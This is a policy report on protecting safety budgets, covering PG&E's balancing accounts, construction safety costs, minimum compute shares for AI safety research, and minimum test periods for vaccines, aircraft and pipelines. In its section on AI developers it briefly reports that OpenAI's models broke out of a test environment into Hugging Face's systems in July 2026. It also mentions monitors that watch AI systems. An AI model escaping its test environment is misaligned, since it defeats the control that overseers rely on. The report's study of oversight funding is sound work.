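Much of the auditing since San Bruno has checked the accounts without examining whether they made anyone safer. The California State Auditor (2014) concluded that the commission lacked adequate processes to oversee balancing accounts and protect customers from unfair rate increases. This is a serious criticism, because a refund rule depends on somebody checking the balance, but it concerns overcharging rather than safety.

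The CPUC's *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (June 2026) later examined all of PG&E's balancing accounts for 2024, for both electricity and gas. PG&E had reported 103 of them, in which customers owed it a net $1.5 billion. The auditors made four findings, and for each they had found a similar problem in an earlier audit of the company's 2021 accounts.

- PG&E misstated the balances of 26 accounts, left out six accounts that had seen no activity and included one that it had already closed. Together the errors understated what customers owed by $3.3 million.
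- It overstated interest by $893,476, mostly because of an incorrect formula in an energy-efficiency account.
- It could not produce the agreed rates behind $394,660 of payments to contractors, nearly all for managing trees near power lines.
- It paid one contractor $2,200 twice, because an invoice charged 16 hours of work for somebody who had worked eight.

PG&E disputed none of this. The earlier audit had produced nine findings, so the company had apparently fixed five of them. The money involved is small, and the reporting error amounts to about 0.2 per cent of the total balance. Mistakes of this size look like poor bookkeeping and are no sign that the company diverted its safety budget. It is more worrying that the same kinds of error came back even though PG&E had changed its procedures after the earlier audit.

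The auditors also compared contractors' daily logs with online maps and visited 26 sites to see whether crews had trimmed the trees. This is a good test for relabelled or imaginary work, which a check of the ledgers alone would miss. However, the auditors sampled only 13 per cent of the spending in 14 accounts and chose the items by judgement, so they could not estimate how common such problems are. They examined whether PG&E had recorded costs properly and for permitted purposes, but not whether the accounts had led the company to do more work.

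Each year PG&E must report how its spending on safety, reliability and maintenance compares with what the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed. For 2020, CPUC staff calculated that its capital spending was 20 per cent above the allowance. For 2024, the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) puts total spending $2.1 billion, or 15.4 per cent, above the allowance.

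PG&E no longer appears to underspend its safety budget overall, but most of its spending above the allowance was on the electricity network, where it was clearing trees and replacing poles to prevent wildfires. Spending on gas operations and maintenance was below the allowance by 28.1 per cent for distribution and 27.3 per cent for transmission and storage, a combined shortfall of $314 million in a single year. The categories are broader than Overland's, so the sums are not directly comparable, and the commission's staff say that many differences from budget arise because allowances are based on old forecasts. Still, 14 years after the San Bruno explosion, PG&E was spending about a quarter less on running and maintaining its gas system than customers were paying for. Customers get back only the unspent money that falls within a balancing account, and for the rest PG&E has the same incentives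 as before the explosion.

A utility can spend more than its total safety allowance and still neglect preventive work, because urgent repairs also count towards the total. The Public Advocates Office told the commission that PG&E had underspent by $101 million from 2020 to 2024 on replacing worn overhead power lines before they failed. In 2024 PG&E overspent by about $220 million on its emergency replacement programme, which includes lines that have already failed. The Office believes that skipping planned replacements led to the emergencies. An independent safety monitor also found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles a year that its own standards required.

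Money is also a poor measure of work when prices rise. For one programme to replace deteriorated equipment on power lines, the commission allowed PG&E $7,415 per job, based on figures from 2016 to 2018. By 2024 each job cost $14,149, mainly because of higher labour costs. PG&E spent 74 per cent more than it was allowed, yet dividing each total by its cost per job suggests that it completed about 9 per cent fewer jobs than the commission had funded. At that cost, a protected budget fixed in dollars would have paid for far fewer jobs than planned.

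The commission now asks utilities to report units of work as well as money. PG&E's answers are incomplete because it gave a completion status only for programmes where it had underspent by enough to require an explanation. It also labelled delayed work "Rescheduled" instead of using the form's term, "Deferred".

The accounts have made PG&E's spending much easier to track. Before San Bruno, the commission could not say what had happened to $183 million, and Overland's staff needed years of old records to produce figures that the company then disputed. Today the commission's staff can identify within a year which programme was underspent and by how much.

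The evidence that the accounts raised spending is much weaker. In the same years PG&E faced the San Bruno penalty, new management, stricter legal duties and the cost of wildfires, and any of these could explain a rise in safety spending. Isolating the accounts' effect would require comparing programmes that received a one-way account with similar ones that did not, before and after the change. The 2024 gas figures suggest that accounts for some programmes did not raise spending across the whole business.

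The accounts have also moved away from their original purpose. The commission used a one-way account for tree management in 2003, but PG&E's main account for that work has been two-way since 2020, according to a CPUC document. In a second article, Flannelly (2026) objects that utilities now use such accounts for routine costs they could forecast, which weakens their reason to control those costs and makes the costs harder to review. She also describes a dispute in which the Public Advocates Office accused PG&E of charging twice for the same workers, once through its ordinary budget and again through an account for disaster costs. The commission has not yet ruled on the dispute. Flannelly's office works to keep bills down, so it worries more about overspending than about neglected pipes. But a company that can count its ordinary staff as disaster spending could probably count them as safety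 spending too.

### Taking safety out of the bidding

PG&E has no rival selling gas through the same pipes, but a construction contractor that spends properly on safety can lose the job to one that does not. A refund rule would not help there, because bidders cut the safety money from the price before anyone pays it. Some governments therefore fix the cost of safety separately. South Korea requires a safety and health management cost in construction, Hong Kong has a Pay for Safety Scheme, and Italy keeps safety costs out of price competition. In a related approach, China requires companies in mining and other hazardous work to set aside safety money for each tonne they produce or as a share of their revenue.

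Suppose two contractors bidding for the same job each expect to spend £9.5 million on the building and £500,000 on guard rails, training and safety staff. One decides to spend only £200,000 on safety, bids £9.7 million and wins. Next time its rival will probably cut safety as well. If the client instead writes £500,000 for safety into every bid and asks the contractors to compete on the rest, a contractor can no longer lower its bid by planning to skimp on guard rails.

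The rule removes the reward for cutting safety before the contract starts, but the winner then has £500,000 for safety and still has a reason to spend less. That reason is much stronger if the client pays a lump sum, because the contractor keeps whatever it saves. Paying for each item after an inspector has seen it works much like a one-way balancing account, except that the client never hands over the unspent money, so it doesn't have to recover it. The contractor can still cut corners on anything missing from the list of items. A list of equipment can't include a slower schedule, for example, though that may prevent more falls than better helmets.

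A levy has a different weakness, because the amount set aside rises and falls with the business. If a mine must set aside £2 per tonne, it reserves £2 million in a year when it digs a million tonnes and £800,000 when output falls to 400,000. But pumping out water and supporting the tunnels may cost almost as much in the second year. A levy on revenue can be worse, because a fall in the price of coal would cut the safety fund even if the miners dug just as much. Either levy can shrink the fund in lean years, when managers are most tempted to cut safety and the ring-fence is most needed. The rules can avoid this by also setting a minimum annual sum, or by letting the fund build up in good years for use in bad ones.

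The case for all these rules is based on incentives and does not by itself show that they reduce accidents. A fixed amount may be too small to matter, or larger firms may already spend more than it requires. A fair test would compare accident rates at similar sites with contracts just above and just below the size at which a rule takes effect, and would check whether firms near that threshold had split contracts to avoid the rule.

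A one-way balancing account requires a regulator that already decides how much a company may collect. The regulator can set an exact figure for each programme because the company has submitted a forecast. The account recovers unspent money well but does little to get the work done. Fixing the cost of safety in a tender requires only a client who is willing to pay, so it can cover thousands of small firms that no regulator could audit one by one. It protects careful firms from being undercut, but the same percentage applies to easy and dangerous jobs unless somebody adjusts it. Neither arrangement would work unchanged for a company that sets its own prices and pays for safety from its own revenue, because it has no customers to refund and no client writing the safety budget into the contract.

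## Computing power and money set aside for safety at AI developers

Safety researchers at AI developers usually need chips more than cash. Money pays their salaries, but a developer can't quickly turn it into compute. Gan reports that Anthropic told investors in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A safety team that suddenly received £50 million would therefore still have to take chips that another team or paying customers were using.

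Researchers use the chips for experiments, such as deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their tests catch it. They also use them to run AI monitors that watch other AI systems at work. A compute reserve helps less with other kinds of safety research, which Anthropic says depend more on human expertise.

Computing time also cannot be saved for later, as money can. PG&E can refund unspent money years after collecting it, but the time a chip sits idle is lost. A rule that reserves compute therefore has to set when the safety team gets it as well as how much it gets.

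### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and aimed to solve the whole problem within four years.

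*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states OpenAI's promise of computing power in two ways. In the first paragraph, which introduces the team, OpenAI dedicates 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, OpenAI spreads the 20 per cent "over the next four years", gives the purpose as superintelligence alignment, and adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

OpenAI promised its alignment initiative 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post overstated the promise by reporting that the mission would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

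Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its chips came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned Superalignment down. The sources said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

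All the sources were anonymous, none said how much compute the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Leike supported part of the account under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Both versions suggest that the compute was never ring-fenced, since a team with a protected reserve would not need a powerful ally at every quarterly review.

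In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it was still upholding it, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. This was partly fair, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had also said the new effort would be in addition to its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI described the purpose as "AI safety" in general, which allowed it to count work it was doing anyway.

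The schedule for the four years was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI's announcement did not say how much compute it had secured, so the table assumes 100,000 chips.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
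| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given safety work almost nothing until July 2026 and still kept its promise. Nobody could prove in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken it, even if Kahn's sources were right on every point.

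Because the pledge covered a fixed stock of compute, it would also have shrunk as a share of what OpenAI owned. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in a model of a fast-growing developer, 20 per cent of today's stock will be 5 per cent of its compute in a year and about 1 per cent in two years.

OpenAI's promise gave no number of chips, yearly schedule, test for what counted, reporting requirement or penalty. Outsiders could have checked a more specific promise. For example, it could have reserved 5,000 named chips solely for jobs approved by the team's leaders from September 2023 to August 2027, required an outside auditor to publish the hours used every quarter, and stated what would happen if managers took the chips back. The executives who turned down the team's requests were also responsible for the company's other research and its products, so the same person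 often both asked for a waiver and granted it.

### What developers report now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the single week from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan points out that the estimate depends on best-effort labelling of the work, and Anthropic calls it conservative.

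Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes it as safety's share of the compute used for that research. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two figures, saying that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to safety monitoring. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use because the other reports agree with Gan on what it means.

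The safety figure is a share of research compute only, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and accounts showing that at least 73 per cent went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. If research takes between 60 and 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total is roughly 4 per cent.

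After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. OpenAI reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and says it will not charge customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

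| | What it counts | Out of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Superintelligence alignment, later "AI safety" | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, no schedule |
| Anthropic's estimate, about 6% | Work labelled as safety | AI research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's monitoring, about 20% | Monitoring of risky work | Compute used by the monitored work | From August 2026 |

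A developer with 1,000 chips might use 600 for research, 36 of them on safety. Another 100 of the 600 do risky work, and monitoring them takes 20 chips from elsewhere in the company. The developer could truthfully report that safety gets 6 per cent of its research compute, that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used for risky work, or that safety research and monitoring together take 5.6 per cent of all its chips. A reader who saw only the 20 per cent figure might think this developer far more careful than a rival that reported 6 per cent.

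OpenAI's monitoring overhead also isn't slack. It grows with the risky work and ends when that work ends, so the 20 chips are not available to anyone who wants to study a strange result.

### Proposals for a minimum share

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government set minimum shares of compute that AI developers must use for serving outside customers and for safety research. Its example figures are 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

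The proposed floor for safety compute would start at about 5 per cent rather than 25 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until the floor produced safety progress without much capability progress, then raise it. Anthropic uses an estimated 4 per cent, so a 5 per cent floor would require only a small increase, and perhaps none, because the 4 per cent estimate is conservative. At 25 per cent, the company would need about six times as much compute for safety as it uses now.

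Outside auditors with nearly as much access as employees would check how companies used their chips. The inference floor, the minimum computing power for serving customers, needs extra rules because a developer could get round it by paying an outside company to generate training data with the developer's own models. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It admits that a company could stockpile data before the rule began.

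The inference floor stops the company from meeting the safety floor with chips taken from customers. Anthropic describes itself as a research lab first and cannot meet all customer demand, so Gan infers that it values a chip in research above the revenue the same chip would earn. With only a safety floor, such a company would probably take chips from customers and leave its capability research untouched.

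Other proposals use a different base. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For a company that gives research 60 per cent of its compute, a third of that would be 20 per cent of the total. That is close to 25 per cent, but it would leave 40 per cent for capability research, eight times what the AI Futures Project would allow.

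A compute floor also doesn't supply researchers. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed. Under a 25 per cent floor, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to find useful safety work for 25,000 of them, or 1,000 for each member of a 25-person team. The easy way to comply would be to run a few very large, uninteresting experiments. Requiring companies to publish the work would expose this, though it wouldn't by itself make the work better.

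The AI Futures Project's own objection is that a constant share of compute slows progress most when models are still fairly weak. The group thinks extra time is worth most later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with the safety research. It would prefer a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, once such assessors exist. Compute shares are easier to check, because an auditor can count chips, while a company can dispute a risk estimate indefinitely.

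### Who should give up the chips

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled mathematically where extra safety compute should come from. The model covers a single developer from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it beats top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

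A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but it may not cut customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

Capability advances with the square root of the compute spent on it. Halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 per cent, and the developer finishes in month 22 instead of month 18, since its compute keeps growing in the meantime. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger at every later moment. The danger per month is

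λ = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability. The first term, h, is the danger of spending time at that level, when a model in use might escape control. The second, k, is the danger of each step forward. Adding log 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both. If the danger adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Extra safety compute can come from customer service or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps every milestone on schedule but reduces their service for 18 months. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which leaves more time to build safety knowledge before each dangerous level. However, the world also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

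A delay also makes customers wait longer for the chips used in capability research. The developer no longer needs those chips for research once it reaches the last milestone, and can offer them to customers. How much customers lose from the delay depends on how many of the chips they could use. Gan compares the two sources from a starting point where safety has 14.8 per cent of compute and customers have 35.2 per cent.

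| Who gives up one more unit of compute | Cut in total danger | Customer service lost | Cut per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the freed chips | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could use none of them | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Slowing research cuts the danger by 25 per cent more than taking chips from customers in both cases, but in the first case customers lose so much from the slowdown that taking their chips is better. Only customers should give up chips if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the last milestone. Below that share, capability research should give up some too.

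Suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of their service over the 18 months. If customers supply all the extra safety compute at a constant rate, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If the developer instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and gradually returns to 5 per cent, the probability falls to 51 per cent with the same loss of service. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects everything that comes after it, and because customers lose less when models are still weak and compute is scarce. If the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 per cent, getting safety compute by slowing research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even when customers could use every freed chip.

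This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 per cent and work up. Gan assumes that a regulator can see exactly how a company uses its chips and enforce any split from the first day, while the low start is meant to teach regulators how to do that. The two can be combined only if regulators learn this before AI automates coding.

The probabilities are much weaker than the reasoning about sources. Gan takes the 75 per cent starting risk from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its plan. In the same example, risk falls to about 40 per cent under careful regulation. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The fall from 75 to 51 per cent therefore follows from those judgements and is not evidence that they are right. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same rule lowers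 it to about 14 per cent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends at the last milestone. In one variant where it continues, the constant-rate rule leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent.

The 63.5 per cent threshold does not depend on the starting risk, but it depends heavily on other assumptions. Gan assumes that the value to customers rises with the square root of the service they receive, a power of one half. With a power of one quarter, extra service loses value faster, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and research should always contribute. With a power of three quarters, the threshold falls to 43 per cent, and customers should supply all the extra compute even if they could use none of the freed chips. Gan calls this power a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

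If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, slowing it is the cheaper way to free compute for safety, however much compute customers could use. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research, based on a 73 per cent share in the company's accounts. But that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent.

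### When safety research makes models better

Each of these schemes needs someone to identify which chips are doing safety research, which is hard because the same work often serves both safety and commercial purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI called this a current alignment technique in 2023, but it also makes a chatbot better at doing what its users ask, which is what they pay for. Superalignment's goal had the same problem, since an AI system able to do alignment research could probably do other AI research too.

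Even if safety research helps capability only a little, that overlap can undo much of the effect of a strict minimum on safety compute. When estimating its plan's effect, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent of compute reserved for safety would help capability as much as another 5 per cent spent on it directly. The company would have only 5 per cent for capability research, so the overlap would double its effective capability effort. At a company already spending 50 per cent on capability, it would add a tenth.

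Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, with a regulator who has to choose a fixed split of computing power before knowing which is true. In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, the chosen split adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk when customers may lose 11.5 per cent of their service. In the other three, it adds up to 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed chips. When safety research also advances capability, spending compute on it delays progress less than the regulator expected, so the regulator asks for too little. This regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much safety work speeds up capability than from learning how productive safety work is.

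The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the need to classify research by requiring companies to publish the results of all work done on the reserved chips and, by default, the code. A company that used the chips for capability research would pay for discoveries that its rivals could then use. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. Safety researchers could ask auditors to keep some details secret, such as code that would reveal how a model is built.

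Publication has drawbacks, which are partly acknowledged in the plan. A company will not want to run safety experiments on its newest model if it has to publish the code, so the work may shift to older systems, where the results matter less. Publication also spreads any capability discovery to every developer, including those in China, whose progress the proposal is meant to slow.

The AI Futures Project also considers letting companies keep the work private while auditors decide what counts as safety research and estimate how much it improves the company's models. The government would then adjust the floor to account for that benefit. This would keep safety researchers working on the newest models, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid. They would also depend on the company's staff to explain experiments that the auditors had not designed.

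A similar question is whether monitoring should count towards the floor. If it did, a developer that monitored half of its chips at a 20 per cent overhead could meet about 10 percentage points of a 25 per cent floor with work it had to do anyway. If it did not, companies would have a reason to monitor less to free up computing power for research. Separate floors for monitoring and research would remove that trade-off, as California's separate accounts did for corrosion and security.

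A floor would also affect how companies label the work that regulators measure. Anthropic's staff had no rule to satisfy in July 2026, so they had little reason to stretch the definition of safety. Once a rule required 25 per cent, anyone classifying a borderline job would know which label helped the company. Chinese firms had a similar incentive when a tax cut depended on their reported R&D. A regulator planning a floor should therefore write the definitions first and have outsiders apply them to a sample of past jobs, to get a baseline from before companies had a reason to relabel.

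## Minimum testing periods for vaccines, aircraft and pipelines

A safety team with plenty of money and chips can still run out of time. Some hazards take weeks to appear no matter how many people look for them, so regulators in several industries set a minimum length for tests as well as their content. They set it in months of follow-up for vaccines, flight hours for aircraft, and hours under pressure for gas pipelines.

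### Two months for a Covid-19 vaccine

In a declared public health emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorisation, which lets people receive a product before the agency has approved it. The FDA must first judge that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. On 6 October 2020 it set out the evidence it wanted for Covid-19 vaccines, including a median follow-up of at least two months after volunteers in the final-stage trials had completed their course of injections.

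A median of two months means that at least half the vaccinated volunteers had been followed for at least that long. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* described the period as two months after the trials ended, which would have taken much longer. If 20,000 volunteers receive their second dose at a steady rate over ten weeks, the middle volunteer receives it in week five. The company meets the standard two months later, when the last volunteers have had less than four weeks of follow-up. Recruiting another 10,000 people late in the trial would lower the median, so the company would have to wait longer.

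In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA office that reviews vaccines, gave the reasons for choosing two months of follow-up. Harmful reactions with a plausible link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, and the extra weeks give doctors time to notice and assess them. The period also helps to show whether protection lasts. Some antibodies produced after vaccination peak within two to four weeks, so researchers who stopped a trial then could mistake a brief early response for lasting protection. Substantial waning might start to show in the second month.

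The two-month minimum was a compromise, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before it fully licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of effectiveness data for its emergency listing. Krause and Gruber accepted that the new technologies in some Covid-19 vaccines were an argument for waiting longer. They defended the shorter period by citing long experience of when vaccine reactions occur, the urgency of the pandemic and the high effectiveness the FDA would require.

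### How the White House resisted

The fullest account of the dispute comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-majority committee of the US House of Representatives. The FDA had told manufacturers informally about the follow-up period in the summer, while they were designing their trials. In September it sent formal guidance to the health department and the White House for approval. Stephen Hahn, who led the FDA, told the committee that White House officials, including the chief of staff Mark Meadows, objected to the 60-day follow-up period. On 23 September President Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn refused to change it because he thought the press would report any change and public confidence in vaccines would fall further.

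The FDA then published the standard another way. On 6 October it released briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet later that month, and included the two-month period in an appendix. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows phoned him to say that the formal guidance had been approved.

Two unnamed administration officials gave a different account, telling NPR that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review (KUNC, 2020). The committee's Republican staff, in *Select Subcommittee Republicans' Findings and Democrats' Failures* (2022), accused Democrats of using the subcommittee to attack political opponents. But the evidence of resistance does not depend on the committee's interpretation. Trump objected publicly, and on 29 September Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine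 centre, emailed Hahn to complain that the continuing ambiguity was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

The two-month period was only guidance, so no law stopped the FDA from accepting less. It survived partly because the agency that wrote it also decided on the applications. Manufacturers had already planned their trials around it, and nine of them had publicly promised in September to apply only after a final-stage trial had shown safety and effectiveness. Once the figure was public, anybody could see if the FDA accepted less. Hahn's fear of bad publicity worked much like the pledges that Schelling described, since it made giving way damaging for the White House as well as the FDA.

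### What the rule did to the timetable

Moderna and Pfizer both started their final trials at the end of July, and each vaccine needed two injections several weeks apart. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that only the first few volunteers would complete two months of follow-up by the end of October, which made a vaccine before the election on 3 November unlikely. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December.

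Besides completing the follow-up period, the companies had to wait for enough infections among volunteers to measure how well the vaccine worked, and the FDA wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group. It is therefore hard to say how many weeks the follow-up rule added. Any added week did serious harm in a pandemic, because people who might have been vaccinated were catching the disease. The FDA responded that a vaccine helps only if people are willing to take it. According to FDA slides summarising a discussion among its advisers, the advisers broadly agreed that the evidence should not fall below the October standard, although some had concerns about the two-month median.

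The White House then put pressure on the FDA's own review, which had no minimum length. On the morning of 11 December Trump publicly demanded that Hahn release the vaccines, and the press reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day. Hahn confirmed that Meadows had called to demand speed and had made an unfinished remark that might have concerned his job. The pressure probably made little difference, because the FDA had decided the previous evening to go ahead. But the episode shows a limit of protecting only one stage of a process, because the follow-up period ensured that the data would exist without ensuring that the FDA had time to read them.

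### Flying hours before an aircraft is sold

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new type of aircraft, it needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of the test flights check particular requirements, and others check whether the aircraft and its equipment are reliable in ordinary use. The regulation 14 CFR 21.35(f) sets minimum hours for the reliability flights. An aircraft with a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certificated aircraft must fly at least 300 hours, and any other aircraft the rule covers must fly at least 150 (text reproduced by ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair firms, 2025).

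The same regulation requires the manufacturer to stop these flights if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to continue, or if it finds a problem that would make further testing too dangerous or the results meaningless. The manufacturer can resume them only when it shows that it has corrected the problem. Without this rule, a company short of time could keep flying a faulty aircraft just to accumulate hours.

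A targeted test checks something an engineer has thought of, such as whether the aircraft can climb with one engine stopped. Ordinary flying also exposes equipment to combinations of cold, vibration, damp and repeated use that nobody planned to test. The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011) describes the purpose of function and reliability testing as finding design or reliability flaws that would otherwise appear very early in an aircraft's life.

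The chance of finding a fault depends on how often it occurs and how long the test runs. If a fault appears at random, on average r times an hour, the probability of seeing it at least once in T hours of testing is 1 − e^(−rT).

| Fault appears on average once in | Chance of seeing it in 150 hours | Chance of seeing it in 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 hours | 14% | 26% |
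| 10,000 hours | 1.5% | 3% |

The rule therefore works well for finding faults that would annoy or endanger the first customers within weeks, but badly for finding rare ones. A fleet of 264 aircraft flying 150 hours each would accumulate almost 40,000 hours and probably reveal even the fault in the last row, but those aircraft would already be carrying passengers.

### The jet that did not have to fly the hours

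Until 2011 the FAA exempted aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less from the reliability flights. The exemption dated from 1950, when planes of that weight were mostly simple personal aircraft with piston engines. By the 2000s manufacturers were designing jets under the limit that were more complex and automated than some 1960s airliners.

The FAA announced in 2004 that it would require the flight hours for future small jets one project at a time, but it left out the Eclipse EA-500 because certification was already under way. Eclipse volunteered to fly 200 hours, half of them after the aircraft received its certificate in September 2006. An FAA team later examined 85 problem reports that users submitted between July 2007 and May 2008. It concluded that most of the problems came from poor reliability rather than any failure to meet the FAA's minimum standards, so passing the targeted tests had evidently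 not made the aircraft reliable. The FAA also issued six orders for safety corrections within a year.

One order concerned a problem with the instruments that measure airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The FAA estimated that the problem cost $2.5 million across the 264 Eclipse jets registered in America, and that mandatory reliability flights would have had at least a 70 per cent chance of finding it. The expected saving is therefore about $1.8 million, or $1.6 million after discounting for the delay in receiving it. A typical 165-hour programme costs about $317,000, roughly a fifth of the discounted saving.

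The FAA counted only one defect and no accidents, which makes the estimate cautious. But the 70 per cent figure is a judgement, and the FAA picked an aircraft that it already knew had a defect. A consultancy, Aero-Cert, objected to the use of Eclipse as evidence, and another commenter argued that an experienced manufacturer would not have had such trouble. Cessna, an experienced manufacturer, said that 150 hours would be an undue burden for anyone fitting a well-developed turbine engine to a simple, well-developed plane.

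Cessna wanted the FAA to decide which aircraft to cover by the number of complex systems they had. The FAA conceded that complexity might be a suitable test, but thought the industry would struggle to agree on a definition and that the argument would delay protection for aircraft that clearly needed it. It chose to cover all turbine aircraft, whatever their weight, even though that means some unnecessary flying. This seems reasonable, given that the weight limit was easy to apply but stayed in place for six decades while the aircraft under it changed.

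A minimum number of hours also needs a rule about which hours count, or manufacturers will relabel other flying to reach the minimum. The FAA counts some flights made for other certification tests if the aircraft already meets the conditions for reliability flying. Britain has the same 150-hour and 300-hour minimums. UK CAA's *GM 21.A.35(f)(1) Flying Time for Function and Reliability Testing*, guidance from the British aviation regulator, allows flying to count if the engines and their systems do not differ significantly from the final design, but recommends that at least 150 of the 300 hours be on a dedicated aircraft built to the production standard.

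Another American rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires an airline to fly at least 50 hours of proving tests, without ordinary passengers, for an aeroplane type whose design has changed materially. A different type of engine counts as such a change, as does any alteration that materially affects how the plane flies. Keeping the old name does not remove the requirement, but the FAA can waive it.

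### The pressure test that older pipes escaped

A gas company tests a new pipeline by filling a section with water and raising the pressure above the line's planned operating pressure. For a line meant to run at 400 pounds per square inch, a test at 125 per cent means holding it at 500. Water barely compresses, so a pipe that bursts during the test releases far less energy than it would if it were full of gas.

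The current 49 CFR 192.505 requires a steel line that will run at 30 per cent or more of its rated strength to hold the test pressure for at least eight hours. Four hours are enough for short or prefabricated sections that the company can't practically test after installation. A spike test raises the pressure further, up to one and a half times the operating limit or the pipe's full rated strength, whichever is lower, for at least 15 minutes within the first two hours of the eight. The higher pressure quickly exposes weak pipe, and the long hold allows time for a small leak to lower the gauge reading.

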